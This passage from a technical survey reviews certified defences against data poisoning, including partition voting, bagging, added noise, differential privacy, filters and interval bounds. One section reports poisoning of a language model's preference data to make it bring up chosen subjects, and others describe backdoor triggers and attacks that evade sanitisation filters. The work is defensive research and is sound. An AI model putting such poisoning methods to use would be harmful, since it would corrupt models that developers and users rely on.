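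On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, base models with 50 labelled images each were right 76% of the time, compared with 23% for those trained from scratch. Their vote was 89.0% accurate, and half the test images had a certified radius of at least 392 flipped labels. On GTSRB with 400 parts, the vote was 95.8% accurate and the median certified radius was 176 flipped labels.

These certificates assume that every image is clean. An attacker who could insert or alter images might change the feature extractor and, through it, all the votes at once. The guarantee can depend heavily on this assumption. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi built a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s almost entirely from the images, which the attacker was assumed unable to change. They sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters and used the 13,007 labels only to decide which cluster was which digit. The classifier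 was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction provably stayed the same with up to 5,952 labels flipped, or 46% of them.

If the features came instead from separate, trusted data, each base model would depend only on that data and its own part. DPA's original proof would then also apply to inserted and deleted images. Levine and Feizi did not test this, but they ran SS-DPA with DPA's hash and got a median radius of 387 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts. Trusted features of the same quality should give a similar radius against insertions. The certificate would not cover poisoning of the pre-training data, which developers often collect from the web.

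*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) divides a dataset into objects known to be clean and objects that an attacker may have poisoned, and splits only the second group into parts. The samples can depend on one another, as long as changing one cannot move another to a different part. In a graph, for example, a hash assigns each edge to a part based on the features of the two nodes it joins. Those features have to be clean, because an attacker who altered a node's features could move every edge at that node to a different part.

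*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to language models, which vote on each token (a word or piece of a word). One experiment compared a single OLMo-1B model, fine-tuned on a whole dataset of human preferences, with a vote among 20 models fine-tuned on separate parts of it. An existing attack poisoned 10% of the dataset to make the model bring up a chosen subject. At the lower of two sampling temperatures, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 36% to 1.5% when the subject was Trump, from 24% to 1.6% for Starbucks and from 9% to zero for immigration.

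With 20 voters, a certificate can cover at most ten poisons, so the ensemble resisted far more poisons than a certificate could guarantee. But an attack designed to defeat the vote might be more effective. If all 20 models start from the same pre-trained network, a certificate also holds only if nobody poisoned the pre-training data.

### Using the robustness of the base models

DPA assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to change a base model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for label flips. Its method, EnsembleCert, works out how many flipped labels each base model can withstand and combines the results. Suppose ten base models vote eight to two, with ties going to the leader. DPA certifies three flips. If changing each model's vote takes ten label flips, an attacker needs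 40 flips to change the four votes required, so the certified radius is 39.

This changes the advice on how many parts to use. In the experiments, ensembles with a few robust base models gave stronger guarantees than ensembles with many parts. Some single certified models also did well enough to cast doubt on whether splitting the data always helps. But the exact calculation works only for sufficiently wide neural networks, and the paper leaves comparable certificates for networks of ordinary finite width to future work. The calculation also doesn't cover inserted or altered images.

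### Training and inference

Splitting the data adds little computation to training, because DPA uses each sample in only one base model. Levine and Feizi needed about 1.5 minutes per part for CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, or 75 minutes in total on one GPU. MNIST with 3,000 parts took about 13.5 hours, much of it the fixed overhead of starting each run. Developers can train the base models in parallel. When the parts overlap, training time grows in proportion to $d$. Rezaei and colleagues report about 3 hours for 250 parts on CIFAR-10 with DPA, with or without a run-off, and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d=16$.

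Inference adds more computation than training, because every base model must process every input for as long as the system is in use. The largest MNIST ensemble that Wang and colleagues tested, with $k=1{,}200$ and $d=32$, contains 38,400 networks. Making the networks narrower as their number grows reduces the computation. With 16 parts on the shrunken ImageNet, Wang and Feizi cut total training time from 5.3 hours for a single model to 2.9 hours, but classifying 50,000 images still took 78 seconds instead of 14. Shared features require less computation at inference, because each image passes through the feature extractor once and the base models can be simple linear classifiers on its output.

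## Certificates from random sampling, added noise and differential privacy

In partition voting, a hash decides which base model each training sample can affect. Other certified defences use randomness instead, in a technique called randomised smoothing. The developer makes a random version of the training set, for instance by drawing a small sample from it or adding noise to the images, trains a model on it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The final prediction is the class that the models choose most often. If an attack barely changes the distribution of these random training sets, it can barely change the vote shares, whatever the learning algorithm does with the data. Researchers first used randomised smoothing against evasion attacks, adding the noise to the test input.

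### Bagging

In bagging, each base model trains on a bag of $k$ samples, which the developer draws at random, with replacement, from all $n$ training samples. Jia, Cao and Gong turned this into a certified defence in 2021. If the attacker has altered $m$ of the $n$ samples, a single draw misses the poisons with probability $1-m/n$, and a whole bag misses them with probability $(1-m/n)^k$. The probability that a bag contains at least one poison is therefore

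$$q=1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

The proof assumes the worst about these bags, namely that their models all switch from the leading class to the runner-up. The leader's share of the vote, $\theta_a$, then falls by $q$, and the runner-up's share, $\theta_b$, rises by $q$. The prediction is safe if

$$\theta_a-\theta_b>2q$$

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) shows that no certificate based only on the vote shares can do better, as long as no two samples are identical.

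Suppose there are 50,000 training images and 200 in each bag, and that 70% of the models vote "dog" and 20% vote "parrot". With 50 poisons, the probability that a bag contains none of them is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. The other 18% of bags contain at least one, so the gap between the two classes has to exceed twice that, or 36 percentage points. The actual gap is 50 points, so the prediction is safe. With 100 poisons, the gap would have to exceed 66 points, and the proof fails. The certified radius is 71 altered images.

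DPA with 250 parts also trains each model on about 200 images. With the same vote shares, it would certify 62 insertions or deletions but only 31 altered images, because each alteration can count as a deletion plus an insertion. In bagging, an altered image keeps its place in the list and counts as one change.

However, nobody can train a model on every possible bag, so the developer estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, whereas DPA's holds with certainty. Allowing for estimation error also makes the radius somewhat smaller.

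The bag size limits the radius, much as the number of parts does in DPA. Even a unanimous vote is safe only if $q$ is below one half, which allows at most 34 poisons for bags of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Clean-label experiments on CIFAR-10 usually allow 500 poisons, and certifying any prediction against that many would require bags of at most 68 images, or about seven per class.

### Noise on labels and images

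The certificate from bagging is no stronger when the attacker changes each poisoned example only slightly. If the attacker can make only limited changes, the developer can try to mask them by adding noise.

In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues used added noise to certify models against attackers who flip training labels but leave the images alone. They flip some labels at random, so that a few more flips barely change the distribution of noisy training sets. Their method uses linear regression, for which they derived a formula that replaces the ensemble of models trained on those sets. Rose and Oprea describe the formula as efficient but loose.

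RAB, a method that Weber and colleagues published in 2023, adds Gaussian noise to every training image. Its certificate limits the combined size of all the attacker's changes, and the attacker may spread them over any number of images. The size is the straight-line distance between the clean and the poisoned training set, when each is written as one long list of pixel values. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a leading class whose vote share is at least $p$, the standard certificate for Gaussian noise gives a radius of

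$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 for a share of 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

Changes of size $\varepsilon$ to each of $m$ images add up to a distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt m$, so many small changes soon exceed the certified radius. Even if 10,000 models all agree, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of $3.2\sigma$. With $\sigma=1$ and changes of size 1, that radius covers ten poisoned images, however large the training set is. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma=1$ is already as large as the whole range from black to white, so there is little room to add more.

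Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, try to keep the images usable. They add Gaussian noise to every training image and then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The certificate still holds because the diffusion model works only from the noisy images, provided the attacker has not poisoned the diffusion model itself. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models this way, which took 15 seconds per model and 1.7 GPU-days in total. Clean accuracy was between 92% and 58%, depending on the amount of noise.

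The threat model is narrower than for bagging because the attacker may make small changes to training images but may not change the labels. The budget again covers all the changes together. At $\sigma=1$, the strongest noise in Hong and colleagues' tests against attacks, 10,000 unanimous models again give a radius of at most 3.2. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels out of 255, a common limit for clean-label attacks, moves the image 1.7 away from the original, so the certificate covers at most three such poisons.

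In practice the defence stopped much larger attacks. When the victim fine-tuned a network that the attacker knew, bullseye polytope succeeded every time without the defence and 4% of the time with noise of $\sigma=0.1$. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Hong and colleagues report success rates between 0 and 16% across seven attacks. They also found that a single round of denoising and training can stop the attacks, although a certificate needs more than one model. These results are good evidence that the defence works against the attacks they tested, but the proof covers very little of that protection.

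BagFlip, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2022, combines bagging with noise and is designed for discrete data, such as images with only black and white pixels. The developer draws a bag and then randomly changes some of its pixel values and labels. Because the certificate counts changed features, BagFlip has no advantage over bagging when the attacker changes every pixel slightly. BagFlip also treats a label as another feature, so labels and pixels must have the same number of possible values. With black-and-white pixels, it cannot certify against label changes on a task with ten classes.

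| Method | What the developer randomises | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging | Which samples each model sees | Up to $m$ training samples, in any way |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Labels | Up to $m$ training labels |
| RAB | All training images | Any number of training images, up to a total distance |
| Diffusion denoising | All training images, with the noise then removed | The same as for RAB, with labels unchanged |
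| BagFlip | Which samples each model sees, their features and labels, and the test input | A limited number of features (and labels) in up to $m$ training samples, and of features in the test input |

### Four limits on the attacker

Rose and Oprea's framework covers bagging and BagFlip as special cases and gives the same certificates for them. It describes an attacker by four separate limits:

- how many training samples the attacker may alter
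- how far each altered image may move from the original
- whether its label may change
- how far the test input may move, which allows for a backdoor trigger

The attacker may not insert or delete samples. The developer draws a random bag of training samples, adds noise to its images and, if necessary, its labels, and also adds noise to the test input. This gives a region of safe combinations of the four limits, whereas most earlier methods gave a single radius.

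The proof needs a measure of how far an attack can move the distribution of randomised inputs. Rose and Oprea use $f$-divergences. For probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ and a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$,

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)\right]$$

If the distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Choosing $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$ gives the total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time under $P$ and 50% under $Q$, it is 0.1. The hockey-stick divergences generalise this by weighting $Q$. For $\beta\ge1$ they equal

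$$\max_A\,\big[P(A)-\beta\,Q(A)\big]$$

where $A$ ranges over all events. For the same coin and $\beta=1.1$, the result is 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05.

Training a model and counting its vote cannot increase an $f$-divergence, so if no permitted attack moves the distribution of randomised inputs by more than $\tau$ in that divergence, none moves the vote shares by more than $\tau$. To certify a prediction, the developer searches all vote shares within $\tau$ of the observed ones for the ones worst for the leading class, and checks that that class still wins. This is a small optimisation problem with three unknowns, the shares of the leading class, the runner-up and all other classes combined. Dvijotham and colleagues introduced the method in a 2020 paper on evasion, and also showed that exact hockey-stick divergences for all $\beta$ give the strongest certificate possible from vote shares alone.

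Computing $\tau$ looks hopeless at first, because there are about $10^{478}$ ways to draw a bag of 100 from the 60,000 MNIST images. But with Gaussian noise, the worst divergence for a bag depends only on the number $s$ of poisons in it, so there are only 101 cases. If each altered image may move by up to $\varepsilon$,

$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr[s\text{ poisons in the bag}]\;\delta\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt s}{\sigma}\right)$$

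where $\delta(r)$ is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions whose centres are $r$ standard deviations apart. For total variation, $\delta(r)=2\Phi(r/2)-1$. If the attacker may also move the test input by $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$, $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2s+\varepsilon_{\text{te}}^2}$ replaces $\varepsilon\sqrt s$.

The table below applies this formula to Rose and Oprea's MNIST settings, with bags of 100, $\sigma=0.5$ and a budget of 1% of the training set. It uses only total variation, so the full method may need slightly smaller gaps.

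| Largest change to each image | $\tau$ | Gap in vote shares needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 58 points |
| 1 | 0.48 | 96 points |
| 2 | 0.62 | Over 100 points (impossible) |
| Unlimited (plain bagging) | 0.63 | Over 100 points (impossible) |

If the attacker can make only small changes, some predictions that bagging could not protect can be certified, but this benefit almost disappears when changes reach size 2. In Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST, the certified radius was likewise much larger than bagging's for changes of size 1 and nearly the same for changes of size 2.

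A change of size 1 is small. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, it amounts to turning one black pixel white or shifting every pixel by about 9 levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10, clean-label attacks with a limit of 8 or 16 levels per pixel can move an image by up to 1.7 or 3.5. With $\sigma=0.35$, the noise level in Rose and Oprea's main CIFAR-10 tests, a single poisoned image moved by 1.7 weakens the certificate almost as much as one changed without limit. Noise at that level therefore adds little to bagging against the clean-label attacks that researchers actually use.

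Combining bags with noise helps most against backdoors. On MNIST-17, the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, RAB's certified accuracy becomes trivial once the attacker has poisoned more than 0.5% of the training set. Rose and Oprea's method keeps certified accuracy above 45% when 2% is poisoned, or 260 of the 13,007 training images. RAB trains on all 260, while a bag of 100 contains only two on average, and moderate noise can cover two small changes. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RAB because Rose and Oprea had to convert its certificate from a different threat model. A certified accuracy of 45% is also low for a task with two classes, where always giving the same answer would be about 50% accurate however many images were poisoned.

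Adding noise to labels improved on bagging only for the two binary tasks, MNIST-17 and a CIFAR-10 task with airplanes and birds. An image has many pixels and remains recognisable when they are noisy, but the model can learn what it shows only from its label. On MNIST-17, heavy noise on images and labels gave certificates for budgets of up to 3.5%. Plain bagging with the same bag size, 30, cannot certify more than 2.3%. However, bags of ten would raise bagging's limit to 6.7%, and Rose and Oprea did not compare against smaller bags. They acknowledge that they do not understand the trade-off between sampling and noise very well.

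The type of noise mattered less. Gaussian noise was best or close to it in most tests. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit applied to the sum of the pixel changes and the poisoned fraction was below 1.2%. For the same kind of limit, Laplace noise was slightly better than Gaussian noise when the poisoned fraction was 1.5% or more.

All these results use ensembles of 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. Rose and Oprea reduce the burden by training many models in parallel, each on only a small bag. But every model still has to classify every test input, as in DPA.

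### Limiting the influence of each sample

The randomness can also come from the training algorithm itself. Differential privacy was developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, by ensuring that no single record has much effect on the output. A training algorithm $\mathcal M$ is differentially private with parameters $a$ and $\delta$ if, for any two training sets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one sample and any set $B$ of possible outcomes,

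$$\Pr[\mathcal M(X)\in B]\;\le\;e^{a}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(X')\in B]+\delta$$

Privacy researchers write $\varepsilon$ for $a$. The $\delta$ here is a number, not the function above. The smaller $a$ and $\delta$ are, the less one sample can affect the result.

A property called group privacy extends the guarantee to several poisons. Changing $m$ samples one at a time multiplies a probability by at most $e^{a}$ at each step, or $e^{ma}$ in total, if $\delta$ is zero. The leader's vote share is then at least $\theta_a e^{-ma}$ after poisoning, and the runner-up's is at most $\theta_b e^{ma}$. The leader still wins if

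$$m<\frac{\ln(\theta_a/\theta_b)}{2a}$$

With vote shares of 70% and 10%, this certifies a prediction against up to nine poisons when $a=0.1$, but none when $a=1$. Ma, Zhu and Hsu used differential privacy in 2019 to bound a model's overall accuracy under poisoning, and Liu and colleagues extended the approach to individual predictions in 2023.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD. At each step, the algorithm includes each training sample with a small probability $\gamma$, computes the gradient of each included sample and shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the parameters. A poisoned sample can therefore move the model only a limited distance at each step, and the noise partly masks its effect.

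Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, found an error in Liu and colleagues' analysis of this algorithm. The error was the assumption that changing $r$ samples could shift the sum of the gradients by at most the maximum length of one sample's gradient. The shift can be $r$ times as large. In the corrected formula, the noise is effectively $r$ times weaker, so the original formula can certify more protection than has been proved.

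Saxena and colleagues also replace the pair $(a,\delta)$ with a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every value of $a$. This profile is the hockey-stick divergence with $\beta=e^a$, the same quantity that Rose and Oprea bound. A single pair discards most of this information, as does the Rényi divergence summary that Liu and colleagues used. Saxena and colleagues compute the profile numerically over all the training steps. They also treat each combination of additions and removals separately, such as 60 additions and 40 removals for a budget of 100, and check that the prediction stays the same for every one. For a given set of vote shares, this gives the strongest possible certificate for DP-SGD without assumptions about how the trained model behaves.

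Profiles for different sources of randomness can be combined, so the same method covers backdoors when the developer also adds noise to the test input. It works for DPA too. If a random choice among $N$ parts decides which base model classifies the input, an attacker who can alter $R$ parts affects the choice with probability $R/N$. With a noisy test input whose own profile is $\delta_b$, the combined profile is

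$$\delta(a)=\frac RN+\left(1-\frac RN\right)\delta_b(a)$$

Partition voting thus gains a certificate against triggers of limited size.

Saxena and colleagues compared DP-SGD with DPA, using 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 and 200 parts on MNIST. All the models started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so the certificates assume that nobody poisoned ImageNet. They claim to improve on the earlier analysis of DP-SGD, but do not claim that DP-SGD beats DPA.

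Their settings allow a rough comparison of the radii. They observe that each step of DP-SGD behaves much like adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\gamma$, measured in samples. On CIFAR-10, $\sigma$ was 3 and $\gamma$ was 0.00256, and eight epochs take about 3,125 steps. Dividing $\sigma/\gamma$ by the square root of the number of steps gives a certified radius of about $21\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ samples, where $p$ is the fraction of models that choose the leading class. If $p$ is 90%, the radius is about 27 additions or removals. DPA with 100 parts would certify 40 at the same level of agreement if the other 10% of votes all went to one class. At 99% agreement, both methods certify about 49. DP-SGD can exceed 50, the most that 100 parts can certify, but only if almost every training run gives the same answer.

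Agreement between models therefore matters more than the choice of method at this scale, and both methods certify against far fewer than the 500 poisons used in the clean-label experiments. Training longer with DP-SGD usually makes the model more accurate, but it also gives each poison more chances to affect the model. By the same approximation, doubling the number of epochs reduces the certified radius by about 30% at a given level of agreement. DP-SGD also takes far more computation to certify than DPA, because the developer has to run it on the full training set many times to estimate the vote shares, whereas DPA uses each training sample in only one model.

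## Certificates for an ordinary, unmodified training run

Certificates based on voting or added noise depend on training in an unusual way. A developer who trains a single model in the ordinary way may still want to know how much poisoning could change it. To prove a limit on that change, researchers have to track the effect of every permitted attack through the training run.

### Outlier removal and a linear classifier

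*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a developer who uses a filter to discard outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the remaining data. The attacker knows the $n$ clean samples and the filter, and adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned points. Only points that pass the filter affect training, so we can assume that all the poisoned points lie in $F$, the set of labelled points that the filter accepts.

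The bound rests on the fact that training minimises the loss. The trained model's total loss on clean data plus poisons can't exceed the total loss of any other model $\theta$. For a fixed $\theta$, the worst possible poisons are $\epsilon n$ copies of whichever point in $F$ has the highest loss. The trained model's average loss on the clean data is therefore at most

$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

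for every choice of $\theta$. To make this bound small, the algorithm repeatedly finds the accepted point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that point and on the clean data. The points it finds along the way also form an attack. If the loss is convex, the training loss under this attack approaches the bound as the number of poisons grows, so the developer gets a limit on all attacks and an example that nearly reaches it.

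The bound applies to test loss only if the model's loss is about the same on clean training data as on test data, and the filter doesn't remove clean samples that matter much to the model. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore call the bound approximate. It doesn't hold for neural networks, whose loss is not convex, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. Computing the bound requires the clean data, which a developer under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing a filter at the design stage.

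"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tested a filter that discards points too far from the centre of their class, either in straight-line distance or along the line joining the two centres. When the filter was given the true centres, the most favourable case, no attack tried on MNIST-17 raised the error above 4%, even with $\epsilon=0.3$, or about 3,900 poisoned points. The certified limit was 7% on MNIST-17 and 10% on a dog-versus-fish task. These certificates cover far more poisoned points than ensemble certificates usually do, but they limit only the average error, and no real developer knows the true centres.

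The same kind of filter did badly on text. On a set of 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, 750 poisons raised the error from 12% to 23%. The data records which of 89,527 words each review contains, and most of those words have little to do with whether the review is favourable. An attacker can use them to build harmful reviews that still pass the filter.

A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poisons. With $\epsilon=0.3$, poisons that exploited this raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-17 and from 1% to 22% on the dog-versus-fish task. They shifted a class centre, which rotated the line between the centres and made the filter accept points far outside the original region. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both tasks for $\epsilon$ up to 0.05, but the theory no longer guarantees that the bound and the attack will be close.

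Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, went on to attack common filters, which flag samples that are far from their nearest neighbours, have a high training loss, or fit poorly with the main directions of variation in the data. Their three new attacks got past a broad range of these filters. With 3% poisoned data, the error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a dataset of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Many older attacks failed against the same filters because their designers had not accounted for them.

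### An interval for every parameter

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced a method that also works for neural networks. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) keeps an interval for every parameter, wide enough to contain every value that the parameter could have reached under a permitted attack. The intervals start with zero width at the initial weights. Each training step then has three parts:

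1. For every sample in the batch, AGT computes the range of possible gradients, given the current intervals. It does this once for the clean sample and once with every permitted change to the sample.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the clean ranges and then adds the $n$ largest effects that poisoning could have, where $n$ is the number of samples the attacker may change in the batch. Dividing by the batch size gives a lowest and a highest average gradient, $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$.
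3. With learning rate $\alpha$, it updates the ends of the interval:

$$\theta_L\leftarrow\theta_L-\alpha\Delta_U,\qquad \theta_U\leftarrow\theta_U-\alpha\Delta_L$$

Suppose a model has one parameter and predicts $\theta x$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$, so the gradient is $x(\theta x-y)$. The batch has two samples, A with $x=1$, $y=2$ and B with $x=2$, $y=4$. The parameter starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the attacker may change one label by up to 1.

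Without poisoning, the gradients are −1 for A and −4 for B. Their average is −2.5, so the parameter moves to 1.25. An attacker can change A's gradient by 1 or B's by 2, so B is the better target. The average gradient then lies between −3.5 and −1.5, and the new parameter lies between 1.15 and 1.35.

In the second step, even the clean gradients are uncertain, because they depend on the parameter. A's gradient is between −0.85 and −0.65, and B's is between −3.4 and −2.6. If the attacker can again change B's gradient by 2, the average is between −3.125 and −0.625. The parameter's interval becomes 1.2125 to 1.6625.

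That interval is wider than it needs to be. The largest value a permitted attack can give the parameter is 1.6125, by setting B's label to 5 in both steps, and the smallest is 1.2625, by setting it to 3 in both. To reach 1.2125, the parameter would have to be 1.15 at the start of the update but 1.35 when the gradient is computed.

This error compounds. In the example, each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.25 and adds 0.2, so the interval is 6.65 wide after ten steps. The range an attacker can actually reach is then only about 0.75 wide, and it never exceeds 0.8, because training keeps pulling the parameter back towards the data.

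The bounds are also looser for networks with many parameters, because AGT chooses the $n$ worst samples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to poison the same samples for all of them. They also weaken exponentially with network depth. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. A larger batch dilutes a fixed number of poisons, and fewer epochs give the intervals less time to grow.

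To certify a prediction, the developer computes the range of each class's score over all parameters in the final intervals. The prediction is safe if the lowest score for its class is above the highest score for every other class.

The certificate assumes that poisoning doesn't change the initial weights, the order of the samples or the rest of the training recipe. AGT allows for $n$ poisons in every batch, but its guarantee covers only $n$ in the whole dataset, because all the poisons might fall in one batch. If the attacker can insert arbitrary samples, the developer also has to clip each sample's gradient, which slightly modifies the training run. Without clipping, a single poison could have an unlimited effect.

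### What interval bounds have certified

Sosnin and colleagues' simplest test was a regression on household electricity use, with a network of one hidden layer and 50 neurons. They obtained useful bounds on the error even when the attacker could alter all 10,000 training samples by a limited amount. The bounds were looser for wider or deeper networks.

The MNIST experiments considered only flipped labels and reduced each image to 32 numbers before training. AGT took seconds, compared with hours for a DPA ensemble of 3,000 models, but DPA's certified accuracy was higher at every poisoning budget. AGT did better than Rosenfeld and colleagues' label-noise method only when few labels were flipped. Multi-class tasks are hard for AGT because its bounds on the usual classification loss are particularly loose.

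In a more realistic test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, using data that excluded the rarest disease. They then fine-tuned its dense layer with scans of that disease, which the attacker might have poisoned. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from the new class. Once the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, the certified accuracy fell to the accuracy of the network before fine-tuning. Beyond that point, the developer has no proof that fine-tuning helped. If the attacker could instead alter the images by up to 0.02 per pixel, about 500 poisoned scans had the same effect.

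The certificates against backdoors were weak. Even with no poisoned training data, changes of 0.009 to the test images brought the certified accuracy below 50%.

The largest network, from a self-driving experiment, predicts a steering angle from a camera image. It has four sizes of convolutional layer and three dense layers, but Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned only the dense ones, using data whose labels might be poisoned. In both the retina and the driving tests, the certificate therefore holds only if the earlier training data was clean. These results are evidence that AGT can certify a short fine-tuning run on part of a network, but they don't extend to a large image classifier trained from scratch.

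### How much of the width is real

*Abstract Gradient Training*, the extended account from November 2025, measures how much of the intervals' width is an artefact of the method. The test used a ten-parameter support vector machine trained for 14 steps on 128 points in two half-moon shapes. The attacker could flip one label. A solver found the lowest and highest values each parameter could take, treating one or more training steps as a single problem. The table gives the sum of the ten widths.

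| Method | Steps solved together | Total width | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation | 14 | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact equations | 1 | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact equations | 5 | 52.2 | About 15 hours |
| Exact equations | 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The AGT intervals were 22 times as wide as the exact ones. Using exact equations for one step at a time removed less than half the width, so most of the looseness came from reducing the result to separate intervals after each step. Training the model with every possible label flip confirmed that some flip reaches each end of each exact interval.

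### Exact certification

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, published in February 2026, replaces the parameter intervals with a single optimisation problem covering the attack, the training run and the test. In a mixed-integer program, some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each sample, a variable equal to 0 or 1 indicates whether the attacker changes it, and other variables indicate whether each neuron is active. The remaining unknowns include the model's weights at every training step. The constraints are quadratic because they multiply unknown weights by unknown inputs.

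A certification method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. AGT is sound but incomplete, because its intervals may be too wide to prove that a safe prediction is safe. The mixed-integer method is sound, and it is also complete if the solver has time to finish. The solver tracks the strongest attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from that attack equals the limit, the attack is provably the worst possible and the certificate is exact. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

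The experiments used one linear layer and allowed the solver one hour on eight processor threads:

| Task | Training samples | Input features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, two species | 80 | 4 | Replace 8 samples with arbitrary ones |
| Diabetes progression (regression) | 320 | 10 | Change 50 target values by up to 0.5 |
| Half-moons | 100 | 9 (expanded from 2) | Flip labels |

On the half-moons dataset, the solver proved an attack optimal only for budgets of up to five label flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For larger budgets it still gave sound certificates, while existing interval methods gave only trivial guarantees on these small datasets. On the diabetes data, the worst attack made the training loss oscillate without settling.

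The number of unknowns grows with the size of the network, the batch size and the number of training steps, and solving time generally grows very quickly with the number of unknowns. Exact certification is therefore far from covering a practical neural network, though it is useful for showing where faster methods give loose bounds. Like AGT's certificates, an exact certificate applies to only one random seed, so a developer who retrains with different initial weights or a different sample order needs a new certificate.

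### Very wide networks

Certificates based on the neural tangent kernel do not need to track each training step. In an extremely wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. The result of training then depends on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel, which can be computed before training.

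Label flips are especially easy to analyse in this setting. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the untrained network outputs zero, and training minimises the squared error completely. The output for a test input is then a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i$$

where the weights $a_i(x)$ depend only on the images. Flipping label $i$ lowers the output by $2a_i(x)y_i$. If four samples contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is 1.0. Flipping the label with the largest contribution leaves 0.2, and flipping the next one as well gives −0.4, which changes the prediction. The certified radius is exactly one flip.

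In 2025, Sabanayagam and colleagues used the kernel to certify graph neural networks against label poisoning. These models classify the nodes of a graph, such as a citation network. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks* describes the certificates as sound and complete for the kernel version of the model, but says this version matches the real network exactly only at infinite width. For a network of ordinary size, the kernel is an approximation, and the guarantee may be incomplete.

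### Attackers who adapt during training

Some models keep learning from their users after release, so an attacker can watch how the model responds and choose each new poison accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies models against this kind of attacker. At every step, the model receives one sample, which comes from the attacker with probability $\epsilon$ and from the clean data otherwise. The attacker knows the model's current parameters and may send any sample $z$ from a permitted set.

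The certificate limits the attacker's average success over a long period. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and let $\lambda(\theta)$ be a score for how much future damage the parameters $\theta$ allow. If $\theta'$ denotes the parameters after the next update, the average loss is at most

$$C=\max_{\theta,z}\;\Big(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

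By this definition, the loss at any step is at most $C$ plus the score before the update, minus the expected score after it. Adding these inequalities over many steps cancels every score except the first and the last. If the scores are bounded, dividing by the number of steps makes those two negligible, so the average loss is at most $C$. Any such function $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for the lowest one.

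Unlike AGT's intervals, this bound doesn't grow with the number of training steps, but Bose and colleagues could compute it only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They tested classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with $\epsilon$ between 1% and 5%. The loss under three kinds of attack always stayed below the certificate, as it must if the proof is correct.

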